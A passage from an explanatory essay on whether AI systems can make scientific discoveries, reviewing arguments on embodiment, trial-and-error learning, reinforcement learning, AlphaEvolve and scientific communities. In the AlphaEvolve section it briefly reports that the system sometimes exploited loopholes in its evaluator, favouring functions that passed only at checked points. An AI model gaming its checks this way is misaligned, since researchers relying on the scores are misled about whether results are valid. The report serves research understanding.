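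The thought experiment was therefore an excellent starting point, but it did not contain the theory. Most of the eight years between 1907 and 1915 went into mathematics, false starts and corrections, work that Zahavy thinks AI systems could plausibly do.

### Leaps without bodily imagery

Balani and Panda offer a counterexample from 1900, when Max Planck explained the radiation given off by hot objects. He assumed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in separate amounts, given by

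E = hν

where E is the energy of one unit, ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a constant. Classical physics allowed any amount of energy, however small. Planck's assumption became the starting point of quantum theory, and he did not reach it by imagining a sensation.

It is doubtful that Planck was responding, as they say, to the "ultraviolet catastrophe", the classical prediction that a hot object gives off infinite energy at high frequencies. Physicists named the catastrophe only later, and historians generally describe him as looking for a derivation of a formula he had already fitted to new measurements. But he does not seem to have relied on bodily imagery on either account.

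Balani and Panda reject the need for a body and propose instead that a system can produce a new axiom in physics only if its errors carry a physical penalty that grows until the system revises the faulty rule. Running a language model uses the same energy whether its answer is right or wrong, so on their view its errors carry no such penalty. This requirement seems no better supported than the one they reject. They have no measurement of the penalty for Planck's errors, and they have not tested whether adding one would improve a machine's hypotheses.

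Some scientists report having no mental imagery, a condition known as aphantasia. One is the geneticist Craig Venter, who led one of the first efforts to sequence the human genome. In 1880 Francis Galton asked scientists to picture their breakfast table and reported that most said mental imagery was unknown to them. William Brewer and Marlene Schommer-Aikins repeated the survey in 2006 and found no scientists who lacked imagery completely. They also concluded that Galton's data did not support his claim. So scientists without imagery are probably uncommon, but some are very successful.

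This is useful evidence against the idea that good science requires vivid mental images. It is weaker evidence on whether science requires a body, because people with aphantasia may still have a good sense of space and movement, and all of them have a lifetime of bodily experience to draw on.

### What do language models lack?

*Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) supports part of Zahavy's fifth step. It contrasts human simulation, which draws on perception and movement, with simulation in language models, which works on words and symbols. The paper attributes models' errors in spatial and physical reasoning to this difference. It also argues that a model's imagined scenarios can contradict each other because no single representation of the world keeps them consistent. However, its evidence for the spatial and physical errors is a 2020 paper,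 which is too old to show how current models perform.

One part of a scientific leap is letting go of the obvious answer. Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested this with abstract puzzles that require no physical knowledge. In the simplest one, an arrow leads from a set with one element into a hidden set, and a second arrow leads from the hidden set into another set with one element. The obvious guess is that the hidden set has one element too. But the puzzle can add these rules:

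- Some operation on the hidden set has to move at least one element.
- Doing the operation twice has to put everything back.
- The operation must not move the element that the first arrow points to.
- The hidden set can have at most three elements.

The only solution is a set of three elements, in which one stays where it is and the other two swap places.

Shi and colleagues gave larger puzzles of this type to 14 models. Three leading models gave an obvious answer in 106 of 108 attempts without the extra rules, and found the correct answer in 159 of 162 attempts with them. Two older models, which answered without writing out their reasoning first, broke a rule in 2,385 of 2,416 answers across the types of puzzle.

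So some language models can reliably give up a default answer when the rules exclude it, but the researchers supplied those rules. Einstein had to work out for himself what a new theory of gravity should satisfy. Zahavy's argument is about this step, and Shi and colleagues say they did not test it. A more direct test would check whether a model trained only on texts from before 1907 could propose the equivalence principle.

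### Farmer's reply

The most detailed answer to Zahavy is Farmer's *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026). Farmer accepts that a body is one way to get useful representations of the world, and that people with bodies created the diagrams and notation scientists use. He rejects only what he calls the Embodiment Necessity Thesis, that a thinker must be in continuous physical contact with the world through a body while making the abduction.

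This thesis requires present experience, which is more than Zahavy's argument needs. In Zahavy's account, Einstein relied on remembered sensations, so requiring past experience would be enough. The only weaker thesis Farmer considers requires inherited experience, and language models already meet that requirement.

Farmer's positive argument also applies to the version in between. He says an inference needs a representation that preserves the relevant structure and makes it easy to use, and that it doesn't matter whether the thinker got it from their own body, a diagram or a textbook. He calls this representational grounding. Contour lines on a map, for example, let a reader see where a hill is steep without climbing it. This is close to Lombrozo's point about Roman numerals, but Farmer adds that the useful form can be on paper instead of in the head.

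Farmer acknowledges that the argument is conditional. It does not establish whether a system without a body can recognise and use the right structure, so he offers an example.

### Gravitational memory and weak lensing

On 10 July 2026, Farmer showed a figure about gravitational-wave memory to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that can take in images. Gravitational-wave memory is the permanent change in the distance between freely floating objects that a gravitational wave can leave behind. He told the model to search the web for similar-looking images and check their sources for ways to improve the theory in the figure. He did not name a field to search.

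The model responded that part of the figure followed a drawing convention from maps of weak gravitational lensing. In weak lensing, the gravity of matter between us and distant galaxies slightly distorts the galaxies' images. Both fields draw stretching as short lines on a sphere, without arrowheads, because a stretch looks the same after half a turn. The model then proposed that the mathematics at the centre of the memory theory was equivalent to the Kaiser–Squires method, which astronomers use to map matter from the distortions it causes.

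One can check this by breaking a pattern on a sphere into components numbered ℓ = 0, 1, 2 and so on, where higher numbers describe finer detail. The operator in the memory theory multiplies each component by

(ℓ − 1) × ℓ × (ℓ + 1) × (ℓ + 2)

This gives 0 for ℓ = 0 and ℓ = 1, then 24 for ℓ = 2 and 120 for ℓ = 3. The corresponding lensing operator gives 0, 0, 12 and 60. The nonzero values differ by a factor of two because the two calculations scale their quantities differently. Both operators remove the ℓ = 0 and ℓ = 1 components, so no method can recover them from the result. In a numerical check, the lensing method recovered the components of an artificial memory signal almost perfectly from ℓ = 2 upwards and lost those added below ℓ = 2, as the formula predicts.

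Farmer calls this an identity abduction, meaning a proposal that two apparently different structures are the same. To count, the proposal must not have been in the prompt, must state which object corresponds to which, and must have a consequence that someone can check afterwards. He argues that a single genuine case is enough to refute a claim of impossibility.

That is correct as logic, but there are several reasons to be cautious about this case, most of which Farmer lists himself:

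- A person supplied the strategy of looking for similar images.
- The figure contained labels and equations, so the model may have relied on those instead of the drawing.
- The session was part of a longer research project using the same model, and Farmer cannot rule out that earlier material influenced it.
- He made the first checks within the same project, and nobody has replicated the result independently.
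- He did not find the equivalence in earlier literature, but does not claim that it is new.

Farmer has designed a benchmark of 30 figures, including misleading ones that a good system should reject, but has not yet published results from it.

Even if every detail holds up, the example is a much smaller leap than general relativity. It joins two existing pieces of mathematics, which makes it combinational novelty in Boden's terms, and neither field has to give up an assumption. Farmer does not expect his method to produce causal explanations or design experiments. His example is better evidence against the claim that all scientific abduction needs a body than against the narrower claim that transformational abduction does.

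The two are not completely separate, though. Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle may itself be an identity abduction, since it treats inertial and gravitational mass as the same quantity. If so, recognising that two things are identical can transform a field whose assumptions had kept them apart.

### Could a simulated world replace a body?

Zahavy's remedy is to give AI systems interactive world models, which simulate an environment and let a user act in it. He contrasts Veo, which generates video, with Genie, which lets an agent take actions and see the results. An agent in a future system like this could cut the elevator's cable and see what happens.

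If a simulation is enough, as Zahavy proposes, the thinker does not need a body, only something to act on that responds in a physically consistent way. Language model agents can already write and run simple simulations of falling objects, so they may differ from what Zahavy asks for only in quality.

A simulation also contains only the physics that its makers or its training data put into it. Davis and colleagues stress that programmers have to choose a model and decide what to simplify before simulating anything. This would be a serious problem for rediscovering general relativity. Suppose the makers of a simulator had assumed that gravity does not affect light. An agent could drop balls in the two elevators and find no difference. But if it could measure finely enough, it would find that light bends in the accelerating elevator and travels straight in the one on Earth, and it would conclude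 that the equivalence principle is false.

A world model that learned from video would not have this assumption built in, but it could not learn the right answer either, because no ordinary video shows a bend of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres. In both cases the agent would have to trust the principle beyond what the simulation showed, and then look for evidence in the real world. Einstein was in much the same position with his imagined elevator. World models might generate more hypotheses of this kind, but they cannot confirm physics that nobody has put into them.

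Zahavy also suggests that future systems may need strong beliefs about how the world should be structured. His example is Kepler, whose belief that the Sun must be central came more from Neoplatonic philosophy than from sensation. The body therefore seems to be one of several sources of productive hunches.

### Fields other than physics

Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences. He thinks mathematics and computer science also require abductive leaps, but says the simulation behind them has to suit the subject. In mathematics, he says, a thinker would explore "the abstract landscape of formal systems".

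A mathematician can explore that landscape by trying out examples, and a computer scientist by running programs. An AI system can do both without a body. Most research on AI consists of writing code, training models and measuring how they behave, so the closest equivalent to Einstein's falling observer would be an experiment on a computer. Zahavy's argument about bodies therefore gives little reason to expect automated AI research to stall, even if he is right about physics. Sutton's claim that a system also has to learn from its own experiments is a separate question.

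## Does discovery require learning from trial and error?

Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that there is a limit to what an AI system can achieve by imitating people. New theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people currently understand, so human writing doesn't contain them. Silver and Sutton want AI agents to create new data by acting, seeing what happens and learning from it, over years instead of within one short conversation.

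Silver and Sutton also apply this to a field's basic assumptions. A system that learned to reason from the ideas of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one that learned from the ideas of 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. To move beyond each view, people had to make hypotheses, run experiments and change their principles when the results contradicted them. They expect an agent that cannot do this to become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

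This seems right about science as a whole but less so about individual scientists. Einstein took his measurements of falling bodies and Mercury's orbit from other people, but he had to try one theory after another himself and reject those that failed.

### Variation, evaluation and retention

In a 2026 talk, *AI Creativity and Discovery*, Sutton divided discovery into three steps. A system has to produce different options, test them and keep using the ones that work, The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports. A purely imitative model manages only the first step. Sutton compares its output to the paper in an old researchers' joke, whose good parts are not novel and whose novel parts are not good. The model can reproduce what is good in its sources or come up with something new, but it can't tell which of the new things are good.

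The American psychologist Donald Campbell described the same process in 1960 and called it "blind variation and selective retention". By "blind" he meant that the thinker doesn't know in advance which variations will succeed, though they need not be random. Campbell held that every real gain in knowledge comes from this process. Experts seem to narrow their search, as when a chess master considers only a few good moves, but Campbell argued that such shortcuts store the results of earlier trials. He also thought that many trials happen in the head, where a thinker tests an idea against what they already know instead of against the world.

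On Campbell's account, a language model is a very large shortcut. Its training text records which ideas survived centuries of testing, so its guesses are far better than random. But those tests covered old ideas, and the record is least reliable for an idea that breaks with them. For a model trained on chemistry texts from before Kekulé, it would have been reasonable to rate a ring of carbon atoms as unlikely.

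Sutton thinks some current AI systems do have the second step. He credits several with "true creativity and true discovery", including the Go program AlphaGo, the theorem prover AlphaProof and Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. Each can test what it produces. AlphaGo can evaluate whether a move makes winning more likely, AlphaProof can check whether a proof is valid, and Claude Code can check whether a program runs. Sutton's claim is about a way of training and using models in which the model does not evaluate its own output while it runs, so it does not apply to agents that test their own work.

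The test can also take place outside the model. Sutton accepts that a person who picks the best of several generated images supplies the evaluation the model lacks. A model without any experience of consequences could therefore contribute the new idea in a discovery, as long as someone or something else checks its proposals.

### Move 37

AlphaGo's most famous move shows what evaluation can add to imitation. In March 2016 the program played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which human players considered too far in at that stage. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

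AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, and it put the chance that a human would play move 37 at about one in 10,000. A program that only imitated people would almost never have played it. But AlphaGo had also played a huge number of games against itself, which taught it to estimate who was winning. During the match, it looked ahead through possible continuations and compared them using those estimates, and the comparison favoured move 37.

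Silver and Sutton use the term "grounded rewards" for signals that come from the environment, such as exam results or the measured strength of a material. They contrast these with ratings from people who judge an action before seeing its consequences. A system that learns from such ratings cannot discover strategies that the raters underestimate. Commentators asked to score AlphaGo's moves might have given move 37 a low score, but their opinion had no effect on who won the game.

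*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classifies move 37 as exploratory creativity because the move followed the rules of Go. That is correct if those rules define the conceptual space. But players also had assumptions about good play. Silver and Sutton say that AlphaZero, a later program that learned without any human games, found new strategies that changed how people play. So trial and error can overturn some of a field's working assumptions. Go is an easy case, though, because the definition of winning never changes and programmers can write it down. Scientists who change a paradigm may also have to change their colleagues' standards for a good answer.

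### How far does checking go?

Suppose that one in every 100,000 samples from a model is a real discovery, and that the samples are independent. The chance that n samples contain at least one discovery is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

For 100,000 samples this is about 63%, and for a million it is over 99.9%. No number of samples will produce a discovery whose probability is zero. A probability of one in 10³⁰ is in practice the same, because nobody could draw enough samples to make the discovery likely.

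The example suggests that imitation can raise the probability of a good idea enough for a search to have some chance of finding it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this to Sutton in his 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*. Sutton disagreed, saying that imitation gives a model no standard of what is right, so there is no real knowledge to build on. He added that in practice, researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into that approach and lose to those whose systems learn from experience. But he treated mathematics as different, because a system there can have the goal of finding a proof.

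AlphaZero did very well without human games, but AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton themselves accept that earlier agents, which learned in simulations with precisely defined rewards, did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world. For those problems, starting from human text seems to be a large advantage, even if it also introduces human mistakes.

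Even an accurate checker can pass far more false discoveries than real ones when real ones are rare. Suppose a million samples contain about ten real discoveries, and a checker passes all of them but also wrongly passes one bad sample in 1,000. It will pass about 1,000 false discoveries, so only about 1% of what it passes will be real. A second checker with the same error rate would leave about one false discovery among the ten real ones, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first checker's. If both made the same mistakes, the second would remove almost none of the false discoveries.

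The quality of the test can therefore matter as much as the number of ideas. A program that checks every step of a formal proof has an error rate close to zero, lower than that of a language model judging whether a research proposal is promising.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a system described in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), combines a language model's guesses with automatic tests. It works in a loop:

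1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any proposed program.
2. Google's Gemini models suggest changes to some of the best programs so far.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. A database stores the programs, and the better ones go into later prompts.

This resembles Hillis's evolutionary sorting program, except that a language model proposes the changes instead of making them at random.

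For example, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (tables of numbers with four rows and four columns) using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The method taught in schools uses 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a four-by-four matrix as a two-by-two matrix of smaller blocks and applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

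The saving grows when the method is applied repeatedly to larger matrices. For matrices with n rows, the number of operations grows roughly as n^2.807 with Strassen's method. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calculates that it grows roughly as n^2.792 with the new one. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) presents a later version with 48 multiplications that also works for ordinary fractions, but claims no measured gain in speed. Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems, where it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

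The Gemini models did not have to learn anything permanently from these trials, because the database stored what had worked. So discovery may require trial and error without requiring lasting changes in the thinker.

People still did a lot of the work. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it sometimes exploited loopholes in the evaluator. For example, an evaluator might be meant to confirm that a function is positive everywhere but check it only at certain points. A search that keeps the highest scorers will favour functions that are positive at those points and negative elsewhere. A faulty checker is therefore worse here than in the sampling example, where bad samples did not become more likely to pass.

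AlphaEvolve also did much better when an expert in the problem gave it advice. Georgiev and colleagues asked it for small sets of points in a finite grid that satisfied a condition about lines. On its own, it found only sets much larger than necessary. They then told it how small a set was possible, without saying how to build one, and it immediately found much smaller sets. Kuhn thought that much of what a paradigm gives people doing normal science is the knowledge that a better answer exists.

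Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts on other projects spent many months working out the hidden constraints and the scoring that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. In those projects, deciding what to reward was a substantial part of the research.

In a result from August 2026, such a search helped to get more out of an existing technique but did not replace it. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the best proven upper limit on the lowest exponent that any method of multiplying very large matrices could achieve, from 2.371339 to 2.371177. About 40% of the gain came from AlphaEvolve's changes to their optimisation program. Like every other improvement in the past 40 years, this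 one relies on a technique called the laser method.

This fits Georgiev and colleagues' assessment that AlphaEvolve is very good at finding constructions already within reach of current mathematics, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. They judged one tool in 2025, and a different system with the same ability to test its ideas might do better.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

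Reinforcement learning goes further than AlphaEvolve by changing the model itself. For mathematics and programming, developers often use verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often.

Most of the experiments use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with only one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, one original model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had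 128 attempts.

Lucky guesses could have explained this, so Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning for its correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The model solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 it produced at least one sound chain of reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly makes good answers more frequent. But training a model on the outputs of a stronger one did give it new ways of reasoning.

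Some later experiments support this. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a model's success rate with one attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its success rate with 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model appeared to have learned to solve through training. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

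Some evidence points the other way, mostly from longer or more carefully arranged training. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks. They reported that it then solved some types of problem that the original model had failed in every attempt. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also found that 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% after progress had seemed to stop. That gain does not by itself show that the original model could never have found the answers.

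*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why standard training tends to keep a model within its existing range. When every attempt at a problem fails, there is no successful reasoning to reward, and these are the problems that require new reasoning. The paper proposes training the model on a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems.

A simple calculation shows why this could work. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each step right one time in ten. It will find the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts, so it will almost never receive a reward. If training on easier problems first raises its success rate to one half per step, it will find the whole solution about once in 1,000 attempts, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further.

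Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) says that training has expanded a model's abilities only if the trained model can solve a problem that the original could not solve in any number of attempts. Taken literally, this standard is almost impossible to meet, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to every sequence of tokens. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce the right solution. AlphaZero began training with nearly random moves, and a random player has some minute chance of beating a champion, but nobody would say that training only brought out an ability AlphaZero already had.

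A more useful question is what a model can do in a realistic number of attempts. The answer seems to vary, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) attributes many of the conflicting results to differences in how well the original model suited the task. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) described the question as still debated.

For discovery, making a model more likely to produce a rare idea can be as valuable as giving it a new ability. If training raises the probability of a discovery from one in ten billion to one in 100,000, an impractical search becomes practical. The falls in pass@k are a more serious concern, because a model that has become more reliable on average may have stopped producing the unusual answers that discovery needs.

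### Do training objectives discourage transformation?

*Creativity in Machine Learning*, from Mihaela van der Schaar's laboratory at the University of Cambridge, says that AI models can combine ideas and explore solutions to a defined problem, but struggle to revise the problem itself. It traces this difficulty to the goals that developers train models to pursue, not just to a few bad training runs.

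Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning–Creativity Trade-off*, work out mathematically how one such goal, rewarding correct answers, affects the variety of solutions. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly by algebra 60% of the time and by geometry 40% of the time. They analyse three common training methods:

- STaR trains the model on its own correct answers. Algebra's lead grows until geometry disappears.
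- GRPO scores each answer against others to the same problem. The 60:40 ratio is stable in theory, but random differences between batches of training examples add up until one approach may vanish.
- DPO trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. It pushes the two approaches towards 50:50, but does nothing to encourage approaches that are different in kind.

One proposal is to add a reward for variety, with a penalty for producing many similar solutions. Under certain assumptions, a model trained this way provably settles on a mixture of good and varied solutions.

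This is a plausible explanation of why success over many attempts can fall, but variety is not transformation. A model might be able to solve a problem in fifty ways without ever changing how the problem was posed. Rewarding correctness also doesn't rule out new assumptions. Kekulé's ring met the standard that chemists already used. If a changed assumption produces more correct answers, reinforcement learning should make it more common.

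The argument is stronger for assumptions that take a long time to prove useful. Einstein had the equivalence principle in 1907 but no correct theory of gravity until 1915. Training that scored each attempt after an hour would have given him no reward for the principle. Silver and Sutton want agents to work towards distant goals, even when some steps bring no immediate benefit or do harm in the short term. If this works, the obstacle is training on short tasks rather than reinforcement learning in general.

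One test supports the laboratory's view, at least for short tasks. *OMEGA* (2025) trains models to solve a type of mathematical problem with a familiar method, then tests them on similar-looking problems where that method fails or becomes impractical. Reinforcement learning helped models solve harder versions of familiar problems but helped little or not at all when they needed a new method. Finding a new method for a given problem is also much easier than changing a field.

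Developers can also make a model search for new assumptions directly, as Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani did. Their method discards rule changes that make the problem trivial or lead back to the same kinds of solution. The method applies generate-and-test to the rules, since the task's fixed requirements can still be used to test each change. This does not need a new training objective, although one might improve the model's choice of rules.

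The hardest case is when nobody has set a task. Van der Schaar Lab's *From Phenomena to Problems* uses the term "open-beginningness" for the missing ability to judge, in the middle of other work, whether something unexpected deserves investigation. Alexander Fleming was not looking for an antibiotic in 1928 when he noticed that bacteria had died around a patch of mould. Most contaminated dishes should be thrown away, and he had no score to check to see whether this one mattered.

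Human scientists have no such score either. They follow up some oddities and ignore others, are often wrong, and find out years later. In Campbell's terms, each decision to investigate is a variation, and the field eventually keeps the ones that prove productive. So these judgements can still work by trial and error, but without an immediate test each trial is slow and expensive. An AI system could follow up many more oddities than a person when this only requires running code, as in much of AI research, but would have less of an advantage when it requires a laboratory.

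## Does discovery require consciousness or membership of a scientific community?

Fleming had spent years working among bacteriologists before he saw the dead bacteria, and that training helped him notice how odd the dish was. Some critics argue that language models don't take part in a research community as he did. Others argue that they lack consciousness, life, or any wish to find something out.

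These arguments are independent. Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, makes the one about communities and sets consciousness aside. He says that, for all he knows, everyone he has met may be a zombie, a being that behaves like a person but has no inner life, and that zombies this convincing would be good enough for him.

### Collins's argument

Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, argues roughly as follows:

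1. Scientists at the frontier meet problems that nobody foresaw, and they have to invent new language to describe them.
2. New language develops in groups. Nobody spoke English before there were groups of English speakers, and no individual controls where English is going.
3. Language models imitate such groups by analysing text, but they do not belong to any group of practising scientists.

On this view, AI systems can make discoveries only in closed spaces, where people have already settled what exists and what counts as a result. Collins accepts that computers can find things in these spaces that people never could. His examples include Go, mathematical problems and protein folding. He calls molecular biology a "hypernormal" science, because its researchers no longer disagree about the basic entities and mostly need time and resources to work through the puzzles.

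Collins's claim risks being circular, because whenever an AI system makes a discovery, someone could say that the field must have been closed. The claim is testable only if people decide beforehand which fields are closed, for instance by checking whether researchers in a field still argue about what counts as a result.

### BACON's tidy table

Collins's main example is BACON, the family of programs that recovered Kepler's third law. If T is the time a planet takes to go round the Sun, in years, and a is its average distance from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance, the law is

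T² = a³

For Mars, T is 1.881 and a is 1.524, so both sides come to about 3.54. For Jupiter, T is 11.86 and a is 5.20, so both sides come to about 141. A program given these numbers in two columns needs only to try powers and ratios until it finds a match.

Collins objects that BACON's data already fitted the law. Much of the hard work had been done before BACON received them. Tycho Brahe, the Danish astronomer whose observations Kepler used, had recorded where the planets appeared in the sky, not how far they were from the Sun. Kepler could work out those distances only by assuming the planets go round the Sun. A column headed "distance from the Sun" therefore already depends on Copernicus's transformation.

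Kepler also had to separate data from noise. One of his models with a circular orbit for Mars disagreed with Tycho's observations by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the full Moon's width. Kepler had worked with Tycho and trusted his observations, so he rejected the model and eventually gave up circular orbits. Another astronomer might have blamed the measurements instead.

This is a good criticism of BACON, but it applies less to systems that can work with raw measurements, choose their own variables and estimate the noise. Kepler didn't collect the data either. If several people can share a discovery, an AI system might do one person's part of it.

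### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Kepler's trust in Tycho is an example of what the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which he summed up as "we can know more than we can tell". *Disembodied creativity in generative AI* (Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig, 2025) gives an example from architecture. Frank Gehry disliked a model of one of his buildings but at first could not say why, so he suggested looking at it for a while and being irritated by it.

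Collins and Thorne describe a scientific case involving the early TEA laser, a type of gas laser. Many builders who worked from circuit diagrams put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed. Builders who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame above the electrode, which kept the connecting lead short. A longer lead has more inductance, which opposes the rapid change in current that the laser needs, but a builder could keep the lead short without knowing anything about inductance.

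Researchers later understood the problem and wrote it down, so a model that learns from papers would eventually have got this knowledge. Collins and Thorne reply that science always has new tacit knowledge at its frontier, so a model that depends on papers is always behind.

They also argue that a radical idea starts with almost no written support, so a model that relies on the statistics of text will be biased against it, as it would have been against Kekulé's ring. Testing unlikely ideas can partly correct this bias. The physicists who ignored the fringe paper had a similar bias. Their reasons included never having heard of the author or the journal, and one acknowledged the risk of "missing an unknown Einstein".

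Language models have already learned a lot of tacit knowledge. Most English speakers can't state the rules of English grammar, yet models learned those rules from examples. So a model can learn a rule that nobody has stated, as long as people's behaviour leaves a record that reveals it. For example, a photograph of the apparatus would show the length of the laser's lead, which a circuit diagram leaves out.

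### Could an AI system take part?

Collins's career suggests that people can gain a lot of expertise through conversation. He distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it as its members do. *faking versus making* describes a test of interactional expertise. Physicists wrote roughly six questions on gravitational waves and emailed them to Collins and to a physicist, who both had to answer without looking anything up. Other physicists then tried to tell which answers were Collins's, and most failed.

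Collins learned this mainly by talking to gravitational-wave physicists over 45 years. The result counts against the view that someone who doesn't do the practical work cannot absorb a community's knowledge. But answering questions about known physics is much easier than adding to it.

Collins and Thorne accept that a language model could in principle join such a group and learn from its conversations, though they think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, which Collins lacks too. They also count emails and text messages as conversation once people have got to know each other face to face. *More problems of large language models*, a 2026 follow-up, classifies 13 kinds of failure and attributes them mainly to the models' sources of information. If that is right, better access to information should fix much of the problem.

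Language models are left out of scientific communities partly because nobody invites them. In a debate that Binz (2025) presents, Schulz and colleagues argue that working with language models is not fundamentally different from working with human collaborators. An agent can already read a team's messages, run its code and answer questions about both, so it can take part in more of a community's work in a field where people work mostly on computers than in one where they build lasers.

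Memory is a more serious obstacle, since an agent's work on a task usually doesn't change the model. The agent can keep notes, but as Franceschelli and Musolesi point out, the same model has to interpret them next time.

### Who coins the new words?

A community has to adopt a new term before it becomes part of the language, but one person can propose it. In 1834 Michael Faraday needed words for what he was seeing in his experiments on electricity and chemistry. He wrote to William Whewell, a scholar in Cambridge, who wrote back suggesting "anode" and "cathode". Whewell was familiar with science, but he didn't need to be in the laboratory to suggest these terms.

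A transformation may not need new words. Kepler used the ancient Greek term "ellipse" to describe orbits, and Copernicus changed what "planet" meant by applying it to the Earth. So a better test of Collins's argument is whether researchers have adopted a concept from an AI system, whatever they call it.

There is little evidence that language models have made conceptual discoveries. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) reported no example comparable to Kekulé's ring, though models have improved greatly since then. Franceschelli and Musolesi cite a later case in which GPT-5.2 simplified some expressions in theoretical physics, spotted a pattern and proposed a new general formula, which can be valuable without giving physicists a new concept.

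The nearest case may come from chess. Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked inside AlphaZero for patterns of play that human games seemed to lack, then used example positions to teach these patterns to four grandmasters. The grandmasters then did better on new positions of the same kind. AlphaZero had something like new concepts, but it doesn't produce language, so people had to extract them.

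AI agents may also coin words for each other. In *LANGUAGE AND INNOVATION*, the linguist Tony Thorne (2026; not Collins's co-author Simon Thorne) discusses a report about agents inventing shorthand that other agents pick up. But much of the description is ChatGPT's summary of the report, and a convention among agents is still far from a concept that changes a science.

### The giant gourd

The other argument is that creativity needs a living or conscious thinker. Zappulli's *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity* bases a version of it on the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese text from the Warring States period (475–221 BCE). In one story, a man named Huizi receives a gourd that weighs more than 100 pounds. He tries to make it into a water container, but it is too heavy to lift. He tries to make a ladle, but it is too big to scoop with, so he destroys it. His friend Zhuangzi asks why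 he didn't use it as a boat.

On Zappulli's reading, Huizi failed because he tried only the uses his culture had taught him. The *Zhuangzi* also describes the world as a "big clump", which people can carve up in different ways. The world does not fully determine how we should represent it, much as an inkblot does not determine what people see in it. Zappulli concludes that creativity means finding new ways to see reality, that it begins in perception, and that only living beings have it.

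The story illustrates transformational novelty well on a small scale, but it doesn't support the last step. Huizi was alive and could see and touch the gourd, yet he still failed. He lacked another way of representing it, and nothing in the story suggests that only a living being could find one. Zappulli also contrasts this view with Boden's, which he describes as combining ideas one already has, but that is only one of her three kinds of creativity.

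*Information and Data Will Never Deliver Creativity* (De Jaegher, 2025) puts more weight on motivation. It argues that true creativity arises from things mattering, and that nothing matters to AI because it has no will to live. Caring about things could explain why people look for new ideas, but a system that cares about nothing can still search for them if someone gives it a goal.

### Creative products and creative producers

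Philosophers often tie creativity to agency, roughly the ability to act on one's own goals. Berys Gaut imagines someone who knocks over paints, which happen to spill onto a canvas and make a beautiful, original painting. Gaut says this person was lucky, not creative. Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes add that calling someone creative is praise, and that people deserve praise only for what they are responsible for.

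Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) argue in *Creativity Reconsidered* that creativity does not require conscious, intentional agency. They treat creativity as an ability to produce new, valuable and surprising things, and a person's intentions as one kind of evidence for that ability. They also show that the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books since about 2017, though they admit that some of those books may deny that AI is creative.

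Whoever is right about the word, Gaut assumes in his example that the painting is beautiful and original. The example works only because a creative product can exist without a creative producer.

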